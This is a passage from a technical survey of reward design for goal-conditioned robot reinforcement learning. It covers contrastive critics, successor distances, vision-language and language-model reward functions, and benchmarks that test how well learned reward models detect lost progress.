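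For an agent that always stays after arriving, Akella shows that the score is the average of γᵀ, where T is the arrival step. This is the value of the ordinary arrival reward, so the discount factor sets the same trade-off between speed and risk as before. For a given average arrival time, the score also favours policies whose arrival times vary. At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes 1 step or 19 with equal probability scores 0.518, while one that always takes 10 scores 0.349, though both average 10 steps. Maximising the score and minimising the average number of steps rank policies the same way if each policy always arrives after a fixed number of steps.

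### Estimating the density with a classifier

The agent cannot compute this reward directly, because it does not know the transition probabilities. C-learning estimates the value without computing the reward. In its simplest form, it trains a classifier C(s, a, x) as follows:

1. Take a recorded state s and action a.
2. Draw a number of steps k at random, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, and use the state k steps later in the same recording as a positive example of x.
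3. Use a state from a random point in the data as a negative example.
4. Train the classifier to tell the two kinds of x apart.

Let m(x) be the density of x among the random states. As with classifiers of present success, the best possible output compares two frequencies:

C(s, a, x) = M(x | s, a) / (M(x | s, a) + m(x))

If the future density is 0.04 and the random density is 0.01, the classifier outputs 0.8. The odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4, equal the ratio of the densities. For another action with a future density of 0.02, the output is 0.67 and the odds are 2. The random density is the same for both actions, so the agent can choose the action with the higher output without knowing either density.

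Step 2 works only for the policy that made the recordings. To learn about a different policy, Eysenbach and colleagues use the fact that the goal can be either the next state or a state after that:

M(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ · the average of M(g | s′, a′)

The current policy chooses the next action a′, so training can still use old recordings. The actual next state is a positive example with weight 1 − γ. A random state has weight 1 + γw and the same target as in recursive classification of examples, γw/(1 + γw), but w is now the classifier's odds for the random state after a′.

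In a small continuous grid world, Q-learning with relabelling had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning when the data came from the policy being evaluated. When the data came from another policy, C-learning's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's. C-learning's predicted densities correctly added up to 1, while Q-learning's added up to less.

The comparison also led to the prediction that Q-learning with relabelling should work best when a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of the substitute goals are random states and the rest are next states. For γ = 0.9, that is 95% random states. The best fraction in the experiment was almost exactly the predicted one, but C-learning, which has no such setting, still did better. On simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best relabelling methods on the simpler tasks and clearly beat them on those where an arm had to move objects.

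### Contrastive reinforcement learning

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give matching pairs of inputs similar embeddings and mismatched pairs different ones. Eysenbach and colleagues apply it to goals by using two networks. One embeds the current state and action as φ(s, a), and the other embeds a future state as ψ(g). Their inner product is the critic:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

In a batch of 256 recorded steps, each paired with a later state from its own recording, every step has one matching future state and 255 mismatched ones. After ideal training,

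f(s, a, g) = log(M(g | s, a)/m(g))

For densities of 0.04 and 0.01, this is log 4, or about 1.39. The policy learns to choose actions with a high f, so the comparison of embeddings replaces both the reward and the value function. C-learning is a related method, but the basic contrastive method is simpler because it learns only from states that actually followed, without using its own predictions as targets.

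The drawback is that the recordings come from attempts at many goals. If a robot often passes the sink on its way to the fridge, those trips count as evidence about reaching the sink. The critic therefore reflects the agent's average behaviour over all goals rather than what it would do if told to go to the sink. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy approximately improves if training excludes recordings whose actions depended too much on the original goal. They keep these recordings in their main experiments because excluding them can make performance worse in practice.

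In the main comparison, only contrastive reinforcement learning solved the hardest task with coordinate inputs, which was to move a block from one bin to another with a robot arm. When the agents worked from images, it was the only method to make progress on this task and on pushing an object with the same arm, though it succeeded less than half the time.

### From probability ratios to a distance

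The negative of the critic, −log(M/m), is small for goals that the agent is likely to reach, so it looks like a distance. But it need not be zero from a state to itself, and it can break the triangle inequality. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct this by subtracting the goal's distance to itself. The random density cancels, leaving the *successor distance*:

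d(s, g) = the minimum over policies of log(M(g | g)/M(g | s))

M(g | s) is the discounted density of future states at g for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The distance defined from M is provably a quasimetric even when actions have random outcomes, a setting where average step counts fail to be one.

Dividing the distance by log(1/γ) expresses it in steps. If the agent can stay at the goal and always reaches it at step 5, the distance is 5 steps. If it arrives at step 5 half the time and otherwise never arrives, the distance at γ = 0.9 is 11.6 steps, so the risk adds 6.6 steps. The arm's risky route across the gap counts as 16 steps at γ = 0.98 and 27 at γ = 0.99, compared with 20 for the safe route.

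The correction also restores the triangle inequality in Akella's example of an agent that goes left or right at random, where average step counts violated it. At γ = 0.9, the successor distance is 7.6 steps from the start to the left-hand state, 7.6 from there to the goal, and 5.4 from the start to the goal. The left-hand state is far from the start because the agent reaches it only half the time, and far from the goal because the agent often gets stuck in that state.

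Dividing by M(g | g) removes the effect of what happens after the first arrival. For a policy that always passes through the goal at step 5 and never returns, M(g | s) is 0.059 and M(g | g) is 0.1, so the ratio corresponds to 5 steps. For the policy that arrives half the time and stays, it corresponds to 11.6 steps. The ratio ranks these two policies in the opposite order from the density objective. For a single policy, M(g | g) does not depend on the agent's next action, so dividing by it does not affect the choice of action.

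To learn the distance, Myers and colleagues write the critic as

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d(s, a, g)

where d is a network that is a quasimetric by construction and c depends only on the goal. They train f to separate future states from random ones, then discard c and use d to train the policy. They tested this on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, using small networks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts:

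| Maze and recordings | Contrastive | Quasimetric reinforcement learning | Successor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 79.8 | 76.8 | 90.3 |
| Medium, "play" | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| Large, "play" | 48.6 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| Large, "diverse" | 54.1 | 51.5 | 74.5 |

The advantage is greatest in the large mazes, where the agent most needs to combine parts of different recordings. A second version, which first learned an ordinary contrastive critic and then fitted a quasimetric to it, reached 59.2% and 63.6% in the large mazes. This suggests that the quasimetric structure helps, but that it helps more when built in from the start.

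### Goals that are regions

When the reward is the probability density at the goal, it can grow without limit as a policy becomes more precise. Suppose one policy always leaves an object inside a cube with 4 cm sides centred on the goal, with every position equally likely. Another leaves it inside a cube with 2 cm sides, also centred on the goal and with every position equally likely, but only half the time, and otherwise drops it far away. Their densities at the goal are 1/64 and 0.5/8 per cubic centimetre, so the second policy scores four times as high if both arrive at the same time and the object stays where it is left. A designer who would accept any position in the larger cube should prefer the first policy, because it always succeeds.

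If the goal is a region, the designer can add up the density over it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this sum is proportional to the value of a reward of 1 for every step inside the region. The designer can estimate the sum by applying the classifier to random states. If 20 of 1,000 random states lie in the region and the classifier gives them average odds of 6, the discounted probability of being in the region is about 20 × 6/1,000, or 0.12.

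This calculation requires a classifier for one fixed policy. In a goal-conditioned agent, the classifier's output for each point describes what happens when the agent aims at that point, so the sum of the outputs does not describe any single behaviour. For that, the policy would need the region itself as its goal.

It is easier to leave irrelevant coordinates out of the goal, as written tests do, so that the classifier compares only the remaining ones. In one maze task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave a four-legged robot only a target position on the floor, so it could reach the goal in any posture.

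### Much deeper networks

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with many more, using the negative distance between the two embeddings as the critic. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal:

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
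|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows a thousandfold improvement, but the humanoid still spends less than 6% of the episode near the goal. The deeper agents beat the other methods on eight of ten tasks. Q-learning methods with relabelling did not improve with more than four layers, so depth alone does not explain the result.

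Part of the benefit came from a better critic. In a maze where the robot first has to move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind a wall, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the route. The deep networks also needed good data. When they learned from the experience of a shallow agent that explored poorly, they did no better than shallow networks. With fixed datasets, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments.

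Performance in the humanoid's U-shaped maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. With 256 layers, the humanoid learned to throw itself over the wall instead of walking round it. The objective depends only on whether and when the agent is at the goal, so it does not penalise going over the wall.

### Working without a reward to inspect

A designer can check what reward a written test or a trained success classifier gives any state. A contrastive critic instead scores an action by how likely the goal is to follow it, so its score depends on the policy and the data. If the agent starts visiting a goal more often, the goal's density among randomly sampled states might rise from 0.01 to 0.04 while its density among the states that follow an action stays at 0.04. The critic's classification probability for that action would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The ranking of actions is unchanged, but a fixed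 threshold on this probability cannot serve as a success test.

Scores for different goals are not comparable either. A goal with a future density of 0.0004 and a random density of 0.00001 has odds of 40. These odds are ten times those of the earlier goal, although the future density is a hundred times lower.

*ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that contrastive critics estimate values accurately only for goals the agent visits often, because visited states supply all the positive examples. Its method adds later states from the same recordings as extra training information, favouring those near the end of an episode. The paper reports more accurate values for rarely visited goals.

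There is also no reward term for adding another condition, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop. A designer can still measure violations, since a classifier for a fixed policy can estimate the discounted share of time the cup spends over the laptop, just as it can for a goal region. As a basic check, the classifier's odds should average close to 1 over random states, because the future density has to add up to 1.

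None of these checks measures how often the agent succeeds, so researchers still evaluate it with a test they write themselves. Eysenbach and colleagues measured the distance between the final state and the goal, and Wang and colleagues counted the steps the agent spent within a set distance of the goal. The designer still has to decide how close counts as success, but can change this without retraining the agent.

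An outside test can also measure arriving and staying separately. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did this on nine simulated tasks. Instead of the goal's coordinates, they gave the policy its direction and distance in the critic's embedding. In one version, the agent also practised reaching *waypoints*, states it had visited before. That version reached the goal more often than standard contrastive reinforcement learning on seven tasks. These are the averages over five training runs for two of the nine:

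| Task | Method | Episodes that reached the goal | Steps near the goal, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, U-shaped maze | Standard | 40.8% | 261 |
| | Direction and waypoints | 55.0% | 238 |
| Arm pushes an object (hard version) | Direction only | 69.0% | 247 |
| | Direction and waypoints | 47.7% | 281 |

In both tasks, the method that reached the goal more often spent fewer steps there, although the differences in steps are within the range of uncertainty. The direction-only and waypoint versions both trained on an objective that gives far more credit for staying at the goal than for passing through it. Even so, in the pushing task, the direction-only version kept the object in the goal region for only 39% of the steps after first reaching it, compared with 66% for the waypoint version. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, because the agent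 kept each waypoint as its target for 25 steps and so recorded many examples of staying in place.

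## Rewards computed from a description in words

A goal in words, such as "Put the cup on the plate", is easier to provide than a photograph or a set of coordinates, but the reward function has to interpret it. Writing a program by hand to interpret every possible instruction and check it against the scene is laborious even in a toy world. The alternatives are to learn the interpretation from examples, use a network already trained on captioned pictures, or have a language model write the program.

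### Classifiers that take an instruction

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) extended the success classifier to instructions. Its agent moves coloured blocks around a grid, following instructions such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and point in any direction, and the blue blocks can be anywhere else. The 36 instructions of this kind together have about 390 million goal states. The classifier learned from 100,000 examples, without a hand-written reward function.

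AGILE trains a classifier D(l, s) to predict whether a state s satisfies an instruction l. The positive examples are instructions paired with states that satisfy them. The negative examples are states that the policy visited, paired with the instruction it was following. The reward is 1 if D(l, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

As in VICE, the negatives include more real successes as the policy improves. AGILE therefore ranks the policy's states by score and leaves the highest-scoring ones out of the negatives. In its best setting, it kept only the lowest-scoring 25%. If 600 of 1,000 states are successes and the classifier ranks them above all the failures, discarding the top 750 removes every success. But it also removes the 150 failures that look most like successes, which are the most useful examples for training the classifier.

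Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, asked people to describe what happened in existing robot recordings. When goals are given in words, hindsight relabelling needs a sentence that is true of each attempt, and these descriptions provide the missing sentence. The robot did not have to be competent, because even a clumsy movement can be described accurately.

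Their classifier takes the first image, the current image and the instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images satisfies the instruction. It needs the first image for instructions such as "move the stapler", because the current image alone does not show whether the stapler has moved. The negative examples are image pairs from recordings with a different description, and correct pairs in reverse order. Some of the pairs from other recordings are mislabelled, because two different descriptions can fit the same event. The reversed pairs teach the classifier that closing a drawer does not count as opening it. Because the classifier receives only two images, it cannot judge instructions that depend on how the motion happens, such as "close the drawer slowly".

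### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, consists of an image network and a text network. Training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use this similarity as a reward without any further training of CLIP. If **s** is the embedding of the current image and **g** that of the description, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

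r(s) = **s** · **g**

To make a simulated humanoid kneel, for example, they used the description "a humanoid robot kneeling". Much of an image's similarity to this sentence has nothing to do with kneeling, since any clear picture of a humanoid robot matches most of the words. They therefore add a baseline description, "a humanoid robot", with embedding **b**. Let **p** be the point closest to **s** on the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

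r(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α**p** + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

With α = 0, this is the original similarity. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal matters. If that position is 0 at **b** and 1 at **g**, it equals

½ + (**s** · **g** − **s** · **b**) / (2(1 − **b** · **g**))

The full correction therefore depends on how much better the image matches the goal than the baseline. Suppose the two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9:

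| Image | Similarity to goal | Similarity to baseline | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling, seen from an odd angle | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.988 |
| Robot standing, in clear view | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.970 |

The original reward prefers the standing robot, and the corrected one prefers the kneeling robot. Rocamonde and colleagues usually choose α between 0 and 1, because the line between the embeddings of two sentences may leave out something that matters.

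A caption describes a scene, so this reward suits goals that a single picture can show. The agent earns it on every step, which favours reaching a pose and holding it. Unless the designer adds a threshold, the reward doesn't define when a goal such as "the cup is on the plate" has been achieved. *MVR* (2026) describes a related method, RoboCLIP, that compares a video of the whole attempt with the text and gives one reward at the end. Because the text can be any sentence, the same network can serve many goals. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an unmodified CLIP to train a single agent on thousands of goals.

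### Asking whether the task succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a vision-language model that produces text, to answer yes-or-no questions about videos. They used a template to turn each task into a question, such as "Did the robot successfully put the cup on the plate?"

The answers come from people who watched recorded attempts and marked the first frame that showed success. If they disagreed about whether an attempt succeeded, the majority decided. Du and colleagues took the median of the marked frames as the point of success and counted later frames as successful unless the robot undid the task. They then cut each recording into short clips and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended after that point.

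To judge a whole attempt, they combine the answers for its clips in one of two ways:

- For robot tasks that depend only on the state of the scene, the first clip must be a failure and the last a success.
- For tasks in a simulated household, where success can be a behaviour, one successful clip is enough.

If a robot puts the cup on the plate and then knocks it off, the first rule counts the attempt as a failure and the second counts it as a success. Both rules use the same question, so the combining rule determines whether the cup has to stay on the plate. The first rule also counts an attempt as a failure if the cup was already on the plate at the start.

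### Grades from 1 to 5

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model has few failures to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to create examples of failure from successful demonstrations.

The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. For a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot, a language model might propose "place pepper in the shelf", which the video partly satisfies because the robot moved the pepper, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it does not satisfy at all. Lee and colleagues call this the inverse of hindsight relabelling, since it turns successes into failures. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A vision-language model then checks each new example and discards those whose grade does not fit this scale:

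| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | Correct region and intent, with one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | All requirements satisfied |

The training set also includes attempts that succeeded or failed naturally, with human evaluators' scores converted to the same scale. The model takes a video and an instruction and returns one grade for the whole attempt. Lee and colleagues chose five grades over a continuous score because people can assign grades more consistently.

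In their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues point out that a model learns to give partial credit for unfinished attempts from artificial failures made by shortening videos, and learns to check which task the robot was given from those made by changing instructions. Neither kind of failure shows a robot that receives the right instruction but puts the cup in the wrong place.

When the grade is the reward, the spacing between grades also affects how much risk the agent should take. A policy that always earns a 4 has an average reward of 4. A policy that earns a 5 in 70% of attempts and a 1 in the rest averages 3.8. Without discounting, the first policy is better, even though it never completes the task. The second would be better only if it earned a 5 in more than 75% of attempts. A designer who wants complete success can convert grades of 5 to a reward of 1 and all others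 to 0, but this removes partial credit.

### Progress, success and preference in one model

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, train one model with three outputs on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people:

- **Progress:** in a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- **Success:** the target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier ones.
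- **Preference:** given two videos and one instruction, the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

Training minimises the sum of the three errors. The progress target uses elapsed time as a measure of achievement. If a demonstrator spends the first 6 seconds of a 10-second video opening a cupboard, the target reaches 0.6 before anyone touches the cup. A failed attempt has no progress target, because its last frame does not show a finished task. It can still be used to train the preference output, because it should rank below a successful attempt even if nobody has scored either.

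The model also learns from two artificial comparisons. In the first, the videos show different tasks and only one matches the instruction. The model is trained to prefer the matching video, and the progress target for the other is 0 throughout. The second compares a successful video with a version of it that plays forwards and then backwards, with progress targets that fall during the reversed part. This teaches the model that progress can be lost, but a reversed video shows a cup moving smoothly from the plate back to the gripper, unlike a cup being dropped. All training videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

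To estimate progress, the model assigns probabilities to ten ranges between 0 and 1 and reports the probability-weighted average. If the robot's arm hides the cup, the model might put half of the probability near 0.2 and half near 0.9. It would then report 0.55, a value to which it assigned little probability.

### Four questions about a dropped cup

These outputs can all be numbers between 0 and 1, but 0.8 can mean that the task is probably finished or that it is four-fifths done. Liang and colleagues therefore sort the 114 models in their survey by what each output measures. The four basic families are outcome, absolute progress, relative and temporal value, and a hybrid family covers models such as Robometer that measure more than one of these.

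Suppose the instruction is "Take the cup from the cupboard and put it on the plate". The robot has to open the door, grasp the cup, lift it out, carry it to the plate and set it down. It has completed four of these five actions when the cup slips. The cup lands either upright on the table or on the floor, where the robot cannot reach it. In both cases only opening the door does not have to be repeated. Accurate answers might be:

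| Question | Just before the slip | After, cup on the table | After, cup on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task done? | No | No | No |
| How far along is it? | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Which is better, before or after? | | Before | Before |
| What can still be achieved? (probability of finishing) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |

A reward based only on whether the task is done has no immediate penalty when the cup slips, because the slip doesn't change the answer. The agent learns to avoid slips only because they delay or prevent success. Some models in this family predict later failure instead of judging the current state, and their output could change as the cup starts to slip.

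The word "progress" can refer to three different quantities here. The table measures progress by the actions that remain. A model that tracks elapsed time would output a slightly higher value after the slip. A model that measures the distance between the cup and the plate might output almost the same value as before, because the cup fell close to the plate.

**Which is better?** A model that compares two moments can detect the loss without placing either on a scale. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a model to compare images from before and after, given the instruction and images of the start and the goal. Its output is a signed *hop*. With progress p before and q after, the hop is

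(q − p)/(1 − p) for a gain, and (q − p)/p for a loss

The slip from 0.8 to 0.2 is a hop of −0.75. Dividing gains by the remaining distance and losses by the distance covered keeps the reconstructed progress between 0 and 1. If the hops themselves were the reward, an agent could collect reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping the cup, because going from 0.5 to 0.9 is a hop of 0.8 and falling back is a hop of only −0.44. Tan and colleagues therefore convert the hops back to progress and use it for reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

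*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows examples in which this model's progress score falls sharply when a robot drops a block. A newer version, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), gives invalid states negative progress. If an attempt becomes invalid when it is 80% complete, the target is −0.8, and if it becomes invalid at 10%, the target is −0.1. The later failure scores lower by design, and the score is not a probability of failure.

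Other models rank whole attempts against each other. An attempt that opened the cupboard but didn't put the cup on the plate would rank above one that never opened the cupboard and below one that put the cup on the plate. The higher-ranked of two attempts may still have failed.

Some models estimate the probability that the robot can still complete the task. If the cup slips onto the table, the robot still has a good chance of finishing, but it has none if the cup falls on the floor. The probability depends on the policy, so a robot that is bad at picking up cups might have a probability of 0.3 after the cup slips onto the table. Other models in the family estimate the time remaining, such as *RynnValue* (2026), which predicts the number of seconds until the task is complete. Its prediction might rise from 2 to 12 if the cup lands on the table, but there is no finishing time to predict if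 the cup lands on the floor.

If the reward is the change in the model's output, a progress model gives a penalty of 0.6 for either a slip onto the table or a slip onto the floor. A model of the probability of finishing gives a penalty of 0.1 for the slip onto the table and 0.95 for the slip onto the floor. Liang and colleagues recommend using completion to decide whether to accept a result, time remaining for scheduling, and the chance of future success to decide whether to intervene.

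### A language model that writes the reward function

A language model can also turn the instruction into a program that calculates the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use GPT-4 as follows:

1. Give the model the task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code.
2. Ask it for 16 reward functions and train an agent with each one that runs.
3. Score each trained agent with a separate measure of task performance.
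4. Return the best function to the model, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and ask for improved versions.
5. Repeat for five rounds and keep the best function found.

Step 3 needs a measure that someone has already written. For 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands, this measure was a binary success test. The language model supplies a reward that is easier to learn from than the test, but the test is still needed to choose the best reward.

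The finished program is readable. One of the paper's examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

0.5 · exp(−30 · rotation error) + 0.3 · exp(−10 · distance to the nearest fingertip) − 0.2 · spin penalty

The target orientation is an input, so the same program works for every target, and an agent could recompute the reward after hindsight relabelling. The number 30 makes the first term strict. The rotation error runs from 0 to 1, and an error of 0.1 reduces that term to 5% of its maximum.

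Reading the code also reveals a mistake in the spin penalty. The penalty applies when the object's speed of rotation is above 0.5 and is proportional to exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)), so it shrinks as the object spins faster, the opposite of what its name suggests. It subtracts about 0.12 from the reward at a speed of 0.6, but only 0.001 at 1.5. A designer can find this error without training an agent, whereas the weights of a vision-language model contain no comparable line to check.

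Like written tests, such programs need the object's position and orientation, so they are easiest to use in simulation. If no performance measure exists, or the existing one does not match what people want, a person can watch the trained agent and describe in words what to change. Ma and colleagues used this method to train a simulated humanoid to run. It ran a little slower than one trained with the best automatically chosen reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

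### What the words leave open

The instruction to pick up a marker omits irrelevant details that a goal image would fix, such as which marker to pick up and where a stapler should be. But an instruction also omits details that matter, so the reward function has to determine them.

One of these is tolerance. In another of their grid tasks, Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. They arbitrarily required the first block to be in the square directly above the second. Their classifier had to infer this rule from examples, because the word itself did not contain it. For a cup that rests partly on the rim of a plate, the decision is in a different place for each method:

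| Method | What determines whether the cup counts as "on the plate" |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained with instructions | The example states paired with the instruction |
| Image and text similarity | The captions CLIP learned from, and any threshold the designer adds |
| Yes-or-no question | The judgement of the people who labelled the videos |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | Whether the labeller treats the position as a minor or a major requirement |
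| Reward code | A number in the program |

Only the last of these is a tolerance that the designer can look up and change directly. With the others, the designer has to show the model cups in different positions and see where its output changes.

Descriptions often omit the order of steps too. "Scan the cup and put it on the plate" probably means that the scan comes first. A model that receives the whole video can check this, but only if it treats the order as a requirement. The designer can make the requirement explicit with a temporal formula or a list of stages and what must be true after each one.

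Some instructions omit the object they refer to. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person says "Stay away" and also demonstrates the movement. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table." The method works only if the omitted object is the reason the demonstration differs from the shortest path. A path that bends away from both a table and a laptop would leave the instruction ambiguous.

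The goal set can also depend on things the robot has not seen yet. For example, "Put the mug where it belongs" refers to different places in different kitchens. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) treats the goal set as unknown at the start, so the robot must infer it from the instruction and what it finds as it explores. The robot must also report when it has finished, and the objective discourages both unnecessary searching and answering too early.

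Instructions also omit side conditions, as written tests often do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers a robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, which should keep the knife away from a cat and a stove and point the blade away from the cat. One of these conditions was left unspecified, and the system had to learn it by asking for ten preferences between possible movements. With the paper's *Informed Prior* method, the best-ranked movements respected all three conditions. With a standard method, the best-ranked movements took the knife much closer to the cat when the unspecified condition was distance from the cat. Such questions can reveal a condition only if the movements being compared differ in that respect, for example in how close they pass to the cat.

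## Testing a learned reward before and during training

A designer can test a network that scores videos by running it on recorded attempts with known outcomes. A slower method is to train a policy on the network's reward and measure the policy's performance with a separate test. Training is the harder test because it changes which attempts the network has to score.

### Scoring recorded attempts

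Tests on recordings often use successful demonstrations and check that the score rises from beginning to end. But in a successful demonstration, the task advances while the robot moves and time passes, so a score that tracks only motion or time will also rise. Liang and colleagues separate these factors with RRM-Bench-1K, a November 2026 benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, including failures. Annotators marked each moment when the robot achieved or undid part of the task. In more than half of the attempts, the correct score falls at least once.

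Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, concentrate the cases in which the task and its usual signs come apart:

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Constraints | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | Score it below a correct placement |
| Persistence | The robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf over | Withdraw the credit |
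| Visibility | The camera cannot see the result | Abstain, or become less certain |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised reward models from 14 methods: Robometer, RoboReward, Robo-Dopamine, RynnValue, Robo-ValueRL, ProcVLM, VLAC, VLAC-Cut, PRIMO-R1, Large Reward Models, SOLE-R1, TOPReward, Flora-Rewarder and GVL. Seven are general-purpose models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. The remaining evaluator is Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

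When GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 or Flora-Rewarder scored finished attempts at the same task, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time. A random choice would have been right less than half the time, and TOPReward did worse than chance. Flora-Rewarder, GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer rarely gave a failure from the first two suites as much credit as a typical success, but VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and the larger version of VLAC did so for at least half of these failures.

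None of the models reliably detected lost progress. The table gives single-camera results for some of them. The general-purpose models received the images of each video in order.

| Model | Correlation with elapsed time | Agreement with final completion | Predicted falls that were real | Real falls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 70% | 24% |
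| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 17% | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 74% | 24% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 18% | 26% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 21% | 4% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 28% | 27% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 0.598 | 0.311 | 16% | 52% |

The first column shows the field's usual measure of a progress model, the correlation between its scores and time on successful attempts. A control that uses only the elapsed time, not the video, gets 1.000, higher than any of the 27 evaluators. RoboReward gets 0.807 but misses 96% of the falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

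About 90% of the changes in the benchmark are rises, so a program could reach that accuracy by always answering "rising". Liang and colleagues therefore also use macro-F1, which averages how well a model detects rises and how well it detects falls, giving the two equal weight. Always answering "rising" scores just under 0.5 on this measure, and half of the specialised single-camera models score lower.

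Whether a model detects a fall in task progress depends partly on the cause. The general-purpose models responded clearly when a robot dropped an object, but when it put one in the wrong place, they predicted a fall barely more often than at other moments. A wrong placement is harder to detect because it looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer responded to wrong placements more often than most models but still missed at least half of them.

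The query format also affects accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of the falls when it saw the whole sequence and 36% when it compared two images at a time, but only a third of the falls it predicted from pairs were real. If a designer tests a model with one kind of query and trains with another, the reward tested is different from the one used in training.

Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every model worse, with the 8B version of RynnValue dropping from 0.570 to 0.441 macro-F1. No model's output could indicate that there was too little evidence to judge, and most models that compared pairs of images still predicted progress when the camera showed nothing of the task. Extra camera views helped models built to accept them, raising the score of the Robo-Dopamine model in the table from 0.483 to 0.569.

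Recordings of real setbacks are scarce. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released 3,156 robot episodes with every error marked frame by frame. Of the 418 marked errors, 400 come from one task, scanning and storing medicine bottles. All the episodes end in success, so they can show whether a score falls and recovers, but not whether it stays low after a failure.

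### New wordings and unfamiliar robots

A reward model should give the same score when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. The paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing the action and describing the goal. Rewording alone could change a model's output from failure to success. Scores became less consistent as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the inconsistency. Models trained specifically as robot rewards were much more consistent.

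A designer can test a reward model on a new task without labelling anything, by pairing the same video with different wordings of the instruction. If "put the cup on the plate" and "place the cup onto the plate" get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Matching verdicts may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

Moving to a new robot can also undo a good result. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to judge whether a robot succeeded, given ten images from the main camera and the final image from any others. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected:

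| Model | 268 attempts, familiar robot | 459 attempts, unfamiliar labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four images | 93.3% | 77.8% |
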